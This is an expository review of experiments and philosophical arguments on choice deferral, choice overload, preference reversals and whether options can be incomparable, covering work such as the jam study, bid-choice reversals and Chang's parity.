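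People sometimes put off choosing because they don't like any of the options. In an experiment presented by Su (2023), 17 of 45 participants deferred more than about a fifth of the time. Low average value of the options predicted deferral better than their similarity did, and people who were willing to defer did so faster when the options were poor. The sample was small, but the result fits a fixed ranking in which waiting comes above a bad purchase, so researchers should not count every delay as a sign of conflict.

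### Too many jams

Adding options can create conflict, but it also gives people more to read and may raise their expectations. The best-known experiment on large assortments changed all three at once. The psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table in an upscale grocery store with either 6 or 24 exotic jams, and gave everyone who stopped a coupon for a dollar off. In 2000 they reported that the larger display attracted more people, but only 3 percent of those who stopped there bought a jam, compared with 30 percent at the smaller one. In another of their experiments, people who had picked from 30 chocolates were less satisfied with their choice than people who had picked from six, and fewer of them took a box of chocolates instead of money as payment (12 percent, compared with 48 percent). Researchers call these effects of large assortments choice overload.

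Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options*, combined 63 comparisons of small and large assortments from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. They expressed each result as the difference between the two assortments divided by the spread of people's answers, with positive numbers meaning that more options did harm. The jam experiment scored 0.77 and the chocolate experiment 0.88, but the average across all comparisons was 0.02 (95 percent confidence interval −0.09 to 0.12). An attempt to repeat the jam experiment with 504 people in a German supermarket also scored 0.02. Overload was somewhat greater in published experiments than in unpublished ones, and in older experiments than in recent ones, which suggests that surprising early results were easier to publish.

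A second meta-analysis, *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman, 2015), reached a different conclusion. It examined 99 results from 7,202 people and found a significant effect of assortment size after accounting for the circumstances of the choice. Larger assortments did more harm when the decision was difficult, the options were complex, people were unsure of their preferences, or they wanted to choose with little effort.

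The two teams differ mainly because an average can hide effects in opposite directions. In one of Chernev's earlier experiments with chocolates, the effect of a larger assortment was 0.72 for people with no clear idea of what they wanted and −0.36 for people with an ideal chocolate in mind, who benefited from having more choice. The midpoint of 0.18 describes neither group, and recruiting more people of one kind would shift the average. Scheibehenne and colleagues found the same influence of prior preferences in their own data, so the two analyses agree more than their main conclusions suggest. Still, explanations chosen after many of the results are known can fit chance patterns as well as real ones, and the average near zero is good evidence that a large assortment alone does not usually stop people from choosing.

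Neither analysis provides much evidence about incomparability. A shopper facing 24 jams may leave without one because tasting them all would take too long, because the best few are very close, or because she fears she will miss the best. All three can happen to someone who could rank every jam after tasting them all. Both teams also counted dissatisfaction and not choosing as signs of overload, although someone who regrets her choice was able to make one. Chernev and colleagues found that satisfaction, regret, deferral and switching to another option worked equally well as measures of overload.

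### Having to choose, and paying not to

Most economic experiments don't let people put off a choice. In *Choice, Deferral and Consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2014) compared choices made with and without that option, using real headphones. Each participant saw menus with different combinations of the same five sets of headphones. Some had to pick one set from every menu, while the others could say "I'm not choosing now." At the end, the computer picked one menu at random for each person, who then made a final choice from it. One in four won the headphones they chose.

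Among people who had to choose every time, 57 percent were fully consistent, compared with 71 percent of those who could wait. Fully consistent people never contradicted themselves, for example by picking A over B from one menu and B over A from another. Part of this gap arises because people who make fewer choices have fewer chances to contradict themselves. When the researchers corrected for this by comparing people with simulated random choosers, the gap shrank from 14 points to about 6. The gap was concentrated among people who described themselves as indecisive in a questionnaire. Of these, 46 percent were fully consistent when they had to choose and 76 percent when they could wait, while decisive people did about equally well either way. Forcing people to choose seems to add contradictions mainly among those who would rather have waited. Some researchers also use such deferrals to work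 out which options a person cannot rank.

Dhar and Simonson argued in 2003 that letting people choose nothing takes more support from some options than from others, especially from middling ones. Evangelidis ran nine preregistered replications of their studies and confirmed only some of their predictions. The option to choose nothing did not systematically draw people away from any particular kind of product.

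Waiting cost money in the headphone experiments. In the second one, winners who had put off choosing from their selected menu lost 50 pence, and those who chose at once and later changed their minds lost £6. Nobody received new information in between. Even so, about a third of the participants in both experiments deferred at least once. Deferral was no more common in the first experiment, where people could try on the headphones before their final choice. This is evidence that people did not defer mainly to get more information, but waiting also cost more in the first experiment (£1), which may have discouraged deferral there.

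The fee in the second experiment came to only about half a penny per deferral on average, because only one of the 26 menus counted and only one person in four won anything. Someone who deferred also had only a 1 in 26 chance of having to think about that menu again, so people may have deferred to save effort. In the first experiment, 58 people put off choosing from a menu with a single set of headphones, where waiting could gain them nothing. Costa-Gomes and colleagues left them out of the main analysis, which kept 86 people who were free to wait. Conflict between options can't explain what those 58 did, and some of them may have misunderstood the rules or not wanted to bother.

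In seven experiments reported in *Decision importance as a cue for deferral*, people put off important decisions more than unimportant ones, even when waiting cost money and brought no material benefit. The effect did not depend on conflict between the options, and disappeared only when one option was clearly the best. People seem to follow a rule of thumb that important decisions deserve time. This makes it risky to compare a choice between two medical treatments with a choice between two CD players. People may take longer over the treatments because health matters more, rather than because the treatments are harder to rank.

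A better experiment would charge a noticeable fee for waiting, guarantee that nothing new will arrive, and vary one other condition at a time.

| Possible reason for waiting | What the researcher changes | What happens if this is the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search for information | Rules out any new information | People stop paying to wait |
| Anticipated regret | Never reveals how the other option would have turned out | Fewer people wait |
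| Fear of blame | Lets people choose in private | Fewer people wait |
| Effort | Makes waiting take as much work as choosing | Fewer people wait |
| Unsure preferences | Gives people practice and asks again a week later | Fewer people wait, and their choices become stable |
| Incomparability | Makes one option slightly better | People go on waiting |

Privacy is worth testing because having to answer to an audience greatly increased delay in the drug regulator experiment. The small-improvement test in the last row cannot settle the matter alone, because someone who is very unsure of her preferences will also keep waiting after a small improvement. Researchers would need to find people who still hesitate after practice and a week's reflection, and then slightly improve one of their options.

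Even then, incomparability would not explain why anyone pays to wait. If the engineer has no ranking of the two jobs and nothing will change by next week, she will face the same choice then with less money. If she pays anyway, she may hope to form a view or want to put off deciding. A researcher could offer her a free coin toss as a third option. She has good reason to accept it if she wants to save effort or avoid responsibility, but to refuse and keep thinking if she believes that one job is better and she hasn't yet worked out which.

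## Experiments in which the same person's preference reverses

Some people who have to answer at once prefer one option when a question is asked one way and the other option when it is asked differently. Psychologists call this a preference reversal if only the way of asking or the surrounding options have changed. Someone with a complete and stable ranking should give the same answer each time, so reversals look like evidence that the person has no such ranking. Some of these experiments test the same person twice, but many compare two groups that are asked different versions, which shows that some people's answers depend on the question but doesn't identify those people.

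### Two options that a person has made equal

In 1975 the psychologist Paul Slovic had people fill in a missing value to make two options equally good, and later choose between them. *Moral preferences in helping dilemmas expressed by matching and forced choice* (Erlandsson, Lindkvist and colleagues, 2020) describes one of his examples, a pair of baseball players. One had a batting average of .273 and 26 home runs. Participants wrote down how many home runs the other, with an average of .287, would need to be just as valuable to his team. Someone who wrote 20 had judged the two players equally valuable, and so had no reason to prefer either when choosing later. Yet people tended to choose the player with the better batting average, which they considered more important than home runs. This is the prominence effect, in which the more important feature counts for more when people choose between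 options than when they match them.

Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, found the effect in decisions about saving lives. One road safety program would cost $55 million and leave 500 deaths a year, while the other would cost $12 million and leave 570. About two-thirds of people chose the first, which spends an extra $43 million to prevent 70 deaths, or about $614,000 each. Other people saw the programs with one cost missing and filled in the amount that would make them equally good. Nearly all of their answers implied that the safer program was not worth $55 million.

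*The prominence effect in health-care priority setting* (Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 1,217 Swedish adults and 131 international experts on health care priorities. Participants compared two treatments for 1,000 cancer patients. One cost 1 million Swedish kronor per patient and killed 1 percent of them. The other killed nobody, and participants filled in the cost that would make the two equally attractive. Someone who wrote 1.2 million was willing to spend at most an extra 200 million kronor to prevent ten deaths. Later in the survey, participants chose between the treatments at the costs they had given. Across this case and a second one about paralysis, the public chose the safer treatment 92 percent of the time and the experts 84 percent.

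Only 660 of the 1,217 Swedish adults gave a usable figure in the cancer case. The others did not price the safe treatment above the risky one, and the researchers think most of them were protesting the question. The experiment therefore provides little information about the people who may object most to pricing lives. It also shows how often people depart from a tie they have declared, but not by how much. Someone who picks the safe treatment at 1.2 million kronor might switch at 1.21 million or hold out until 5 million.

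Erlandsson and his co-authors used the same method to study whom people would help. In their study, 940 people matched a project for female patients with one for male patients, and 88 percent valued the sexes equally. At least a month later, 150 of them chose between projects they had matched, and 85 percent chose the project for women, although the instructions suggested tossing a coin if the two seemed equally good. A tie-breaker could explain that result, since a person can value men and women equally and still lean slightly toward women when the numbers are the same.

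Tie-breaking is a weaker explanation for the choices of people who had valued children above adults. They had already given children extra weight, so they faced a choice between helping fewer children and more adults, and 73 percent chose the children. The effect did not appear in every dilemma. Of 46 people who had given extra weight to patients who had partly caused their own disease, only 18 chose to help those patients.

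Persson and colleagues suggest that people want to be able to justify a choice, and that "nobody dies" is easier to defend than "it costs less". *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* reports the same contrast across a wider range of tasks. When people chose between options or said how strongly they preferred one, they favored the option that was better on the main feature more than when they matched options or named sums of money. Ratings fell in between.

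The prominence effect, like the emotional trade-offs that Luce studied, can make a person seem to give safety absolute priority, even though she put a finite price on it earlier in the survey.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

*Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) reports experiments with pairs of bets that had nearly the same average payoff. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1. The long shot had a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. In the first experiment, 173 male students chose a bet from each of six pairs and, about an hour later, named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

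The students chose the safe bet about half the time. But 127 priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but pricing the safe bet higher, was rare, and 144 students never made it.

Simple carelessness can't explain why students chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher in 42.5 percent of cases, while making the opposite reversal in only 3.1 percent. Lichtenstein and Slovic supposed that students truly preferred the safe bet in some proportion *p* of cases and sometimes misreported their preference when choosing or pricing. To fit the results, *p* × (1 − *p*) would have to equal 0.295, but it can never exceed 0.25, its value when *p* is one-half. Indifference is also an unlikely explanation. On a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), students who had chosen the safe bet rated their preference at 3.10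 on average when they reversed and 3.06 when they were consistent.

The researchers proposed that people price a bet by starting with the amount they could win and adjusting downward, but not far enough. This hardly matters for the safe bet, which is worth almost the full $4, but it inflates the price of the long shot. People choosing between the bets have no such starting point. Tversky later described a more general principle of compatibility, in which a feature counts for more when it matches the kind of answer people have to give. For example, a question about dollars draws attention to the dollar amounts in a bet.

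In the third experiment, 14 students played the bets for real money on a roulette wheel after long instructions and several chances to revise their answers. Six reversed every time they had chosen the safe bet, and five did so some of the time. One student whom Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed chose the safe bet three times out of three, but his final prices were 550 points for the long shot and 400 for the safe bet. He should therefore be willing to buy the long shot for 550, swap it for the safe bet he prefers, and sell that for 400. He would then have neither bet, as at the start, but 150 fewer points. Someone could repeat these trades with him until he ran out of points, which is why economists call the trick a money pump.

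The researchers interviewed 11 of the students who had reversed. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing about the money pump. The other two insisted that their answers reflected how they felt. One student said he used "two different models" for the two tasks and would not change them. The interviewer pressed harder the longer a student held out, so some may have given in rather than discovered a mistake.

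In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among casino patrons in Las Vegas. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott expected stronger incentives and stricter controls to eliminate the reversals, but reported in 1979 that the reversals persisted. Many later experiments have reproduced them, making this one of the more reliable findings about inconsistent preferences.

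Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, tested whether reversals come from choices or from prices. They offered 101 people a long shot (a 30 percent chance of £40) and a safe bet (a 70 percent chance of £15). They asked people to price each bet and also to choose between it and sure amounts from £4 to £12, repeating every choice four times. Someone who always takes the bet over £7 but never over £8 values it at about £7.50.

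Measured this way, the median value was a little over £9 for the safe bet and £7 for the long shot. People chose the safe bet in 83 percent of direct choices, so the two measures agreed. Only ten of the 101 people showed a reversal in either direction. When the researchers asked people for prices directly, the usual reversals were common again. Most of the inconsistency therefore seems to arise when people name a price. The results also weaken the case that people had no ranking of these bets, although a person without a ranking could look just as consistent if she always chose the bet with the better chance of winning.

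### Judging one thing at a time

The psychologist Christopher Hsee showed in 1996 that people may value an item differently when they see it alone than when they see it beside another. He asked people what they would pay for two secondhand music dictionaries.

| Dictionary | Average price when seen alone | Average price when seen together |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 entries, like new | $24 | $19 |
| 20,000 entries, torn cover | $20 | $27 |

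Hsee's explanation, called evaluability, is that some features are hard to judge without a comparison. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad. When people see both dictionaries, they can compare the numbers of entries, and they give that feature more weight. In a related study, Hsee found that when people judge each gift alone, a giver seems more generous for a $45 scarf than for a $55 coat. This result held up in a large international replication in 2018.

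On this account, people reverse their preference because they lacked information, and once they have it they can rank the dictionaries. Erlandsson and colleagues apply the same reasoning to charity, where people pay less attention to how many lives a project saves when they see only one project.

People can also value a part less after considering the whole. Baron describes a study by Kahneman and Knetsch in which one group would pay about as much for better rescue equipment as another group would for a whole disaster program that included it. The second group, when then asked about the equipment, offered much less for it. A government that asks citizens what rescue equipment is worth to them will therefore get very different answers depending on what it asks first.

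### Adding a third option

A new option can change how people choose between the original ones. In 1992, Simonson and Tversky offered some people a choice between $6 and an elegant pen, and 36 percent took the pen. When they added a less attractive pen, 46 percent took the elegant pen and almost nobody took the new one. This is the attraction effect, in which more people choose an option because a similar but worse one is available.

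They also asked people to choose between cameras. Half picked a $170 model and half a $240 one. When the researchers added a $470 camera, 22 percent picked the cheapest, 57 percent the middle one and 21 percent the most expensive. In this compromise effect, an option gains support by becoming the middle one. As with the second CD player, a fixed ranking can't explain the increase from 50 to 57 percent, unless it was due to chance.

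To explain these effects, Simonson and Tversky proposed that people judge a trade-off partly by comparing it with the other trade-offs on offer, and that they avoid extremes. Both effects would also make sense for someone who can't rank the original options and wants a reason to pick one. The elegant pen is clearly better than the other pen, while the $6 isn't clearly better than either. But a shopper who is unsure how good a camera she needs might reasonably take the middle of the range as a clue to what most people buy.

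Researchers disagree about how often the attraction effect occurs outside the laboratory. In 2014, Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found it when they described products by numbers, but usually not when people saw pictures or experienced the products. Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn also had trouble producing it with pictures and verbal descriptions. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto, who had first reported the effect in 1982, replied that it depends on people noticing that one option is worse than another and having no strong preference beforehand. If they are right, the effect should be weaker in many ordinary purchases, where people know what they like or can't easily see which product is worse.

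### Choices that go in a circle

Someone who picks A over B, B over C and C over A has made cyclic choices. Unlike the reversals above, a cycle can occur even when every question has the same form. In 1969, Amos Tversky produced cycles with five gambles whose payoffs fell from $5 to $4 in steps of 25 cents, while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. Some people ignored the small difference in odds between neighboring gambles and took the larger payoff, but noticed the difference between the first and last gambles and took the better odds. So they preferred each gamble to the next one down the list, but the last to the first.

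Tversky had selected eight of his 18 participants for the main experiment because an earlier session suggested that they might behave this way. People's choices also varied when he repeated a pair, so he had to work from the option each person chose more often. In 2011, Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued that this method can create cycles that nobody has. Suppose that a diner's mood changes from day to day, and that each of these rankings applies a third of the time:

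- soup, salad, pasta
- salad, pasta, soup
- pasta, soup, salad

She picks soup over salad on two days out of three, salad over pasta on two days out of three, and pasta over soup on two days out of three. Her majority choices form a circle, even though she has a perfectly consistent ranking every day. Regenwetter and his co-authors therefore tested whether some mixture of consistent rankings could produce the choices people made. For three options, one condition is that

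P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

The diner's choices just meet the condition, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Most of the data they examined also met it, including data from a new experiment modeled on Tversky's. They concluded that variable preferences explain most of the apparent cycles.

Random variation can also make one kind of cycle more common than its opposite. Loomes and Pogrebna imagine 100 people who like a long shot and a safe bet equally, but whose choices vary more when the long shot is involved. Offered a sure amount a little above what either bet is worth to them, each person has a 27 percent chance of choosing the long shot over the cash and a 93 percent chance of choosing the cash over the safe bet. If they choose the safe bet over the long shot half the time, about 0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5, or 12.6 percent, will make all three choices and complete a cycle. Only 2.6 percent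 will complete the opposite cycle. A researcher who saw 12 cycles in one direction and three in the other might wrongly conclude that these people have circular preferences.

If people had to choose between options they couldn't compare, their choices would form a particular kind of cycle. Someone who can't rank law against music might pick law one day and, on another day, pick music over a slightly better-paid law job, even though she prefers the better-paid law job to the original one. Tversky's gambles don't fit this pattern, because none was simply an improved version of another.

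### Lives saved and lives lost

Wording can change moral judgments as well. In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One program would save 200 people for certain, while the other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two percent chose the certain program. When the question said instead that 400 people would die under that program, only 22 percent chose it.

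*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments from 109 articles, with 49,564 participants. In experiments that gave each wording to a different group, the groups' answers differed by an average of 0.50 standard deviations, which puts a typical answer under one wording beyond about 69 percent of the answers under the other. The effect was about the same for students and non-students, and only slightly smaller when no lives were at stake.

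Published studies probably exaggerate the effect. Small experiments with weak effects were largely missing, and many results clustered just inside the usual threshold for statistical significance. When the researchers filled in 93 results that seemed to be missing, the estimate fell to 0.22. At that size, a typical answer under one wording would be beyond about 59 percent of the answers under the other. The correction relies on guesses about unpublished work, but the effect is probably real and smaller than the famous disease problem suggests.

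Only 19 of the articles tested the same people on both wordings, while 86 used separate groups. The average therefore can't show whether most people shift a little or a few people shift a lot. Some critics also doubt that the wordings mean the same thing, since "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will be. McDonald and colleagues argue that when the meanings are the same, a judgment that changes with the wording must be wrong at least once. That is true for someone who thinks one program is better, but someone who finds the programs equally good, or can't rank them, may pick either without making a mistake.

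### Three explanations of reversals

According to the theory of constructed preference, people often don't have a ranking ready and work one out while answering, so the question affects how they do it. *Salience* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2021) traces many such effects to attention, which goes to whatever is surprising or contrasts with its surroundings. Data from Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) suggest that people may instead combine the same information by different rules. Under some conditions, they seem to add the appeal of a bet's odds to the appeal of its prize when they rate it, but multiply the two when they price it. Suppose a person scores the appeal of the odds and prize at 9 and 3 for one bet, and 4 and 7 for another. Adding favors the first bet (12 to 11), while multiplying favors the second (28 to 27), even though the person's view of the odds and prizes hasn't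 changed.

Some economists think that people do have preferences but make more errors when a comparison is complex. In a 2023 paper on cognitive uncertainty, Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber asked people how sure they were that they had made the best decision for themselves. People who were less sure gave answers closer to the middle of the range and responded less to changes in the odds. Cassidy Shubatt and Jeffrey Yang proposed in 2024 that options are easier to compare when they are similar feature by feature, or when one is better in nearly every way. A 99 percent chance of $4 is easy to compare with $3.90 in cash, but a 33 percent chance of $16 is not. On this account, people will price the second bet less accurately.

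Errors need not cancel out. As Loomes and Pogrebna recount, MacCrimmon and Smith pointed out in 1986 that nobody can sensibly price the safe bet above $4, while a price of $8 or $10 for the long shot isn't obviously wrong. People who are unsure can therefore overprice the long shot by more than the safe bet. The same reasoning predicts that the pattern will reverse if people state a probability instead of a price, and a 2007 experiment by Butler and Loomes found some support for this.

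A third explanation is that people's preferences are incomplete and that they follow whatever cue the question offers. Suppose the engineer with two job offers would refuse the long commute for an extra $5,000 a year and accept it for $25,000, but has no preference at amounts in between. If someone asks her what difference in pay would make the jobs equally good, she may say $12,000 because the question requires a number. When the jobs are $12,000 apart, she may take the shorter commute because that choice is easier to explain. She would show the prominence effect without having misjudged anything.

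The three explanations make different predictions.

| What the researcher does | Constructed preference | Errors from complexity | Incomplete preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the same question many times | Answers are stable within each format but differ between formats | Random errors average out, though a bias may remain | Answers are stable only if the same cue is present |
| Makes the options easier to compare | Reversals continue if the format still draws attention to the same feature | Reversals become rarer | Reversals continue |
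| Slightly improves one option | The improvement counts for as much as that format allows | People choose the improved option a little more often | The choice usually stays the same |
| Asks how sure people are | People may be sure of both answers | People are less sure where they reverse more | People may say that they have no ranking |

The bet experiments best fit the explanation that preferences are constructed. Students felt as strongly about choices they later reversed as about the others, and Loomes and Pogrebna found regular patterns within each type of task but not between types. The dictionary and charity experiments better fit the explanation based on complexity, since people's judgments change once they have something to compare an option with. Incomplete preferences could explain many of the same results, but none of these experiments tested for them separately. In most cases,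 people had to choose an option or write a number, and had no way to say that they couldn't honestly do either.

A reversal alone therefore can't prove that two options are incomparable, because a person with a complete ranking will reverse if she misprices a long shot, misreads a number or changes her mind between questions. Consistent choices don't prove that the options are comparable either, since someone without a ranking may always fall back on the same rule. The small-improvement test can't distinguish these cases reliably. If the employer offers another $1,000 and the engineer still takes the shorter commute, she may have no ranking at that price, or choosing may make her give the commute too much weight.

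Baron also objects to concluding that people lack values because they construct their answers. Someone may care about wild animals but not know how an oil spill affects sea otters, so she has to guess when she is asked in a survey what preventing a spill is worth. Her answer will depend on the wording of the question, though with enough time and information she might settle on a stable answer.

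## Philosophical and formal theories of options that cannot be ranked

The small-improvement test comes from a philosophical argument that some options have no ranking, even for a person who is calm, consistent and well informed. If the argument succeeds, someone who can't decide between two careers may be judging them correctly. Philosophers have drawn at least five different conclusions from the argument, and economists have a mathematical model that fits most of them.

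### The small-improvement argument

Suppose that a student could become a lawyer or an artist, and neither career seems better for her. The argument has three premises:

1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the artistic one.
2. The legal career with an extra $1,000 a year is better than the legal career without it.
3. The legal career with the extra $1,000 is still not better than the artistic one.

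If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than the legal career would also be better than the artistic one, so the legal career with an extra $1,000 would be better than the artistic one. By the third premise it isn't, so the original careers are not equally good. By the first premise, neither is better than the other.

In 1958, R. Duncan Luce published a version of the argument about preferences, which he credited to Howard Raiffa, and the philosopher Ronald de Sousa gave another in 1974. Raz applied the argument in 1986 to judgments about what is better. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, named the argument and added that all three premises must compare the options in the same respect, such as how good they are as careers. For example, Mozart can't simply be better than Michelangelo, but he can be more creative or better at chess.

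"Better than" can still be transitive under this argument. The improved legal career is better than the original one, but the original is not better than the artistic career, so transitivity does not imply that the improved legal career is better than the artistic one. The argument can nevertheless seem to show that transitivity fails, and Boot (2008), in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*, notes that Raz himself used the phrase "failure of transitivity".

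In the career example, "not better than" is not transitive. The improved legal career is not better than the artistic one, and the artistic one is not better than the original legal career. If the relation were transitive, the improved legal career would not be better than the original, but it is better because it pays $1,000 more. "Not an ancestor of" isn't transitive either. Your grandmother is not an ancestor of your neighbor, and your neighbor is not an ancestor of yours, but your grandmother is your ancestor. In a complete ranking, "not better than" is always transitive because it means "worse or equally good".

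In *Small amendment arguments*, Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) show that this is one of three related arguments for the same conclusion. They derive the exact conditions under which such arguments reveal incomplete preferences, and conclude that the arguments need not be a problem for rational choice.

### A hidden fact about which is better

Perhaps one career is better and the student doesn't know which. If art would be better for her by the equivalent of $8,000 a year, she could easily fail to notice, and an extra $1,000 for the lawyer would still leave art better. The philosopher Donald Regan defended this epistemic view, which needs no new relation between values and explains why people gather information before they choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers reach a similar conclusion from language, arguing that because of how comparative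 words like "better" work, one of any two things must be at least as good as the other.

Ignorance doesn't fully explain why the student stays undecided, though. If she thinks that each career is equally likely to be the better one, and by the same amount, she should take the extra $1,000. Defenders of the epistemic view have to add that she is unsure even of her best estimate.

Chang's first reply is that in matters of taste, a person can know everything relevant and still be undecided, as with the lemon sorbet and the apple pie. A small improvement may not settle the choice, since a slightly more fragrant cup of jasmine tea may still not taste better than a cup of coffee. The philosopher Jeff McMahan objected that the memory of the coffee fades before the tea arrives, as had happened to him with whiskeys. Chang suggested comparing two dresses in view at the same time instead.

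As an example of a less personal judgment, she imagines a hiring committee that has read everything two philosophers have written, consulted experts around the world and concluded that neither is more talented. She argues that the committee has positive evidence for this conclusion, not just a lack of evidence that one is better. Anyone who thinks such committees are always wrong should explain why careful people keep making the same mistake.

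Chang also offers a version of the argument that doesn't depend on any particular judgment. She assumes that a single dollar can't turn a worse career into a better one. The legal career is worse than the artistic one at a low enough salary and better at a high enough salary, so at some salary in between it must be neither better nor worse. If the careers were exactly equal at that salary, 50 cents more would make the legal career better and 50 cents less would make it worse. A single dollar would then turn a worse career into a better one, which contradicts the assumption, so the careers can't be equal either.

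A defender of the epistemic view can reject the assumption and say that such a dollar exists, although nobody can find it. This position is consistent, but it implies that a legal career might be worse than an artistic one at $83,411 a year and better at $83,412.

### Incomparability and the case for parity

Constantinescu (2011), in *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy*, describes Raz as holding that it is false that the first option is better, false that it is worse and false that the two are equally good. This position takes the argument's conclusion at face value and explains why more thought may not help the student, since there is no ranking for her to discover. According to Raz, she can use reason to establish that both careers are worth choosing, but she has to choose between them by an act of will.

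Some philosophers also infer incomparability from moral dilemmas, in which a person regrets whatever she chooses. Griffin thought that this regret often arises instead because one good can't replace another. A person who prefers two scoops of vanilla ice cream to one of chocolate may still miss the chocolate.

The main objection to strict incomparability is that very different things are often easy to compare when one is excellent and the other is poor. Chang develops this into an argument for parity, which she calls the chaining argument. Suppose that Mozart and Michelangelo pass the small-improvement test for creativity, so that neither is more creative and they are not equally creative. The argument then goes as follows:

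1. Imagine a series of sculptors, starting with Michelangelo, each slightly worse than the one before in a single respect and otherwise the same. The last is a terrible sculptor called Talentlessi.
2. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable.
3. A small change in a single respect can't make two comparable artists incomparable.
4. Mozart is therefore comparable with the sculptor just above Talentlessi, and with the next, and so on up to Michelangelo.

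If Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable but none of the three usual relations holds between them, there must be a fourth.

Chang accepts that the third step has exceptions. Suppose a rule says that one society is better than another only if somebody is better off in it and nobody is worse off. Two people have well-being of 10 and 9 in the first society, and 9 and 10 in the second. The rule can't rank these societies, but if the first person's well-being in the second society rises from 9 to 10, the second society becomes better. This small change makes an incomparable pair comparable. Chang therefore limits the argument to cases where people can balance one consideration against another.

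Boot argues that this limit assumes what Chang needs to prove. He scores three careers for pay and working environment:

| Career | Pay | Working environment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 10 |
| C | 1 | 5 |

Career C is worse than B on both counts, so nobody has to weigh pay against environment to compare them. If C's pay rises one point at a time, it eventually passes B's 5. From then on, C pays more but B is more pleasant, so comparing them requires weighing pay against environment. Someone who doubts that the two can be weighed will accept the early comparisons and reject the later ones. Starting the chain with a career that pays a few cents more than B doesn't help either, because people can ignore a few cents without weighing them against anything.

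Boot doesn't claim to have proved that A and B are incomparable, but his objection greatly weakens the chaining argument. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that the chaining argument also relies on the vagueness of the word "comparable", much as removing grains from a heap of sand one at a time can seem to prove that a single grain is a heap.

Chang thinks parity helps people to choose, because a choice between comparable options can be justified. Boot replies that parity and incomparability leave the student in the same position. She may choose either career, has no overriding reason to choose one over the other, and can't treat them as interchangeable. Chang has since argued that a person whose options are on a par can create a reason by committing to one. This brings Chang's position closer to Raz's, since both hold that the will completes the choice.

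### Rough equality

Griffin and the philosopher Derek Parfit proposed that such options are roughly equal. Parfit imagined a poet and a novelist competing for a literary prize, with neither worse than the other. A second poet may be slightly better than the first without being better than the novelist. Parfit later described the first poet and the novelist as imprecisely equal. He thought this imprecision did not come from vague words and would remain even if we knew all the facts.

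This proposal fits the many comparisons in which nobody can say how much better one thing is than another. In *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, Chang agrees that achieving a lifetime goal adds far more to a person's life than a gourmet meal does, but finds it hard to believe that the achievement adds exactly 6.4 times as much.

Rough equality behaves very differently from equality. If two candidates are each exactly as good as the novelist, they must be exactly as good as each other, but both poets can be roughly equal to the novelist even though one poet is better than the other. The name also suggests that the choice matters little, which is untrue of careers. Chang argues that imprecise equality is a fourth relation, and that Parfit should call it parity. She now suspects that Griffin meant something closer to vagueness.

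### "Better" as a vague word

Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, argues that "better than" is vague in the same way as "bald", which has borderline cases that counting hairs wouldn't settle. He compares an adventurous career with a secure one, imagining the secure career at different incomes. The secure career is better if its income is very high, and the adventurous one is better if the secure career's income is very low. At incomes in between, there is no definite answer. Raz would say that in these cases it is false that the secure career is better, while Broome says that it is neither true nor false.

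Broome's argument starts from the edge of the zone, which seems blurred because it is hard to believe that the secure career is better at $85,000 and that this becomes false at one cent less. At an income within the blur at the top of the zone, it is false that the adventurous career is better, but not false that the secure one is. Broome claims that this difference is enough to make the secure career better, and he calls this the collapsing principle.

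Broome defends it with a story about Canberra, which names suburbs after great Australians. The two candidates for the next suburb are Exe and Wye. Wye is definitely not greater than Exe, but it isn't definitely true that Exe is not greater than Wye. The suburb should obviously go to Exe, and since the prize is for greatness, Exe must be greater. If the same reasoning applies to careers, the secure career was better at that income and there was no blur. A zone like Raz's therefore can't have blurred edges. Broome finds sharp edges implausible, so he concludes that the whole zone is vague.

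Many philosophers have offered counterexamples to the collapsing principle. Suppose two apartments are identical except that one has a glimpse of water, which makes it better only if it counts as a sea view, and whether it counts is unsettled. It is then false that the apartment without the glimpse is better, and unsettled whether the apartment with the glimpse is better. The principle implies that the apartment with the glimpse is definitely better, which seems wrong. Broome also admits that his own theory has a sharp boundary where "the secure career is better" stops being true, and he calls this the lesser evil.

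However, Elson argues in *Incommensurability as Vagueness* that vagueness explains most of the puzzling features of these cases without the principle. Rabinowicz (2009) shows in *Incommensurability and vagueness* that a formal model can include both vague comparisons and options that have no ranking, so the two are compatible.

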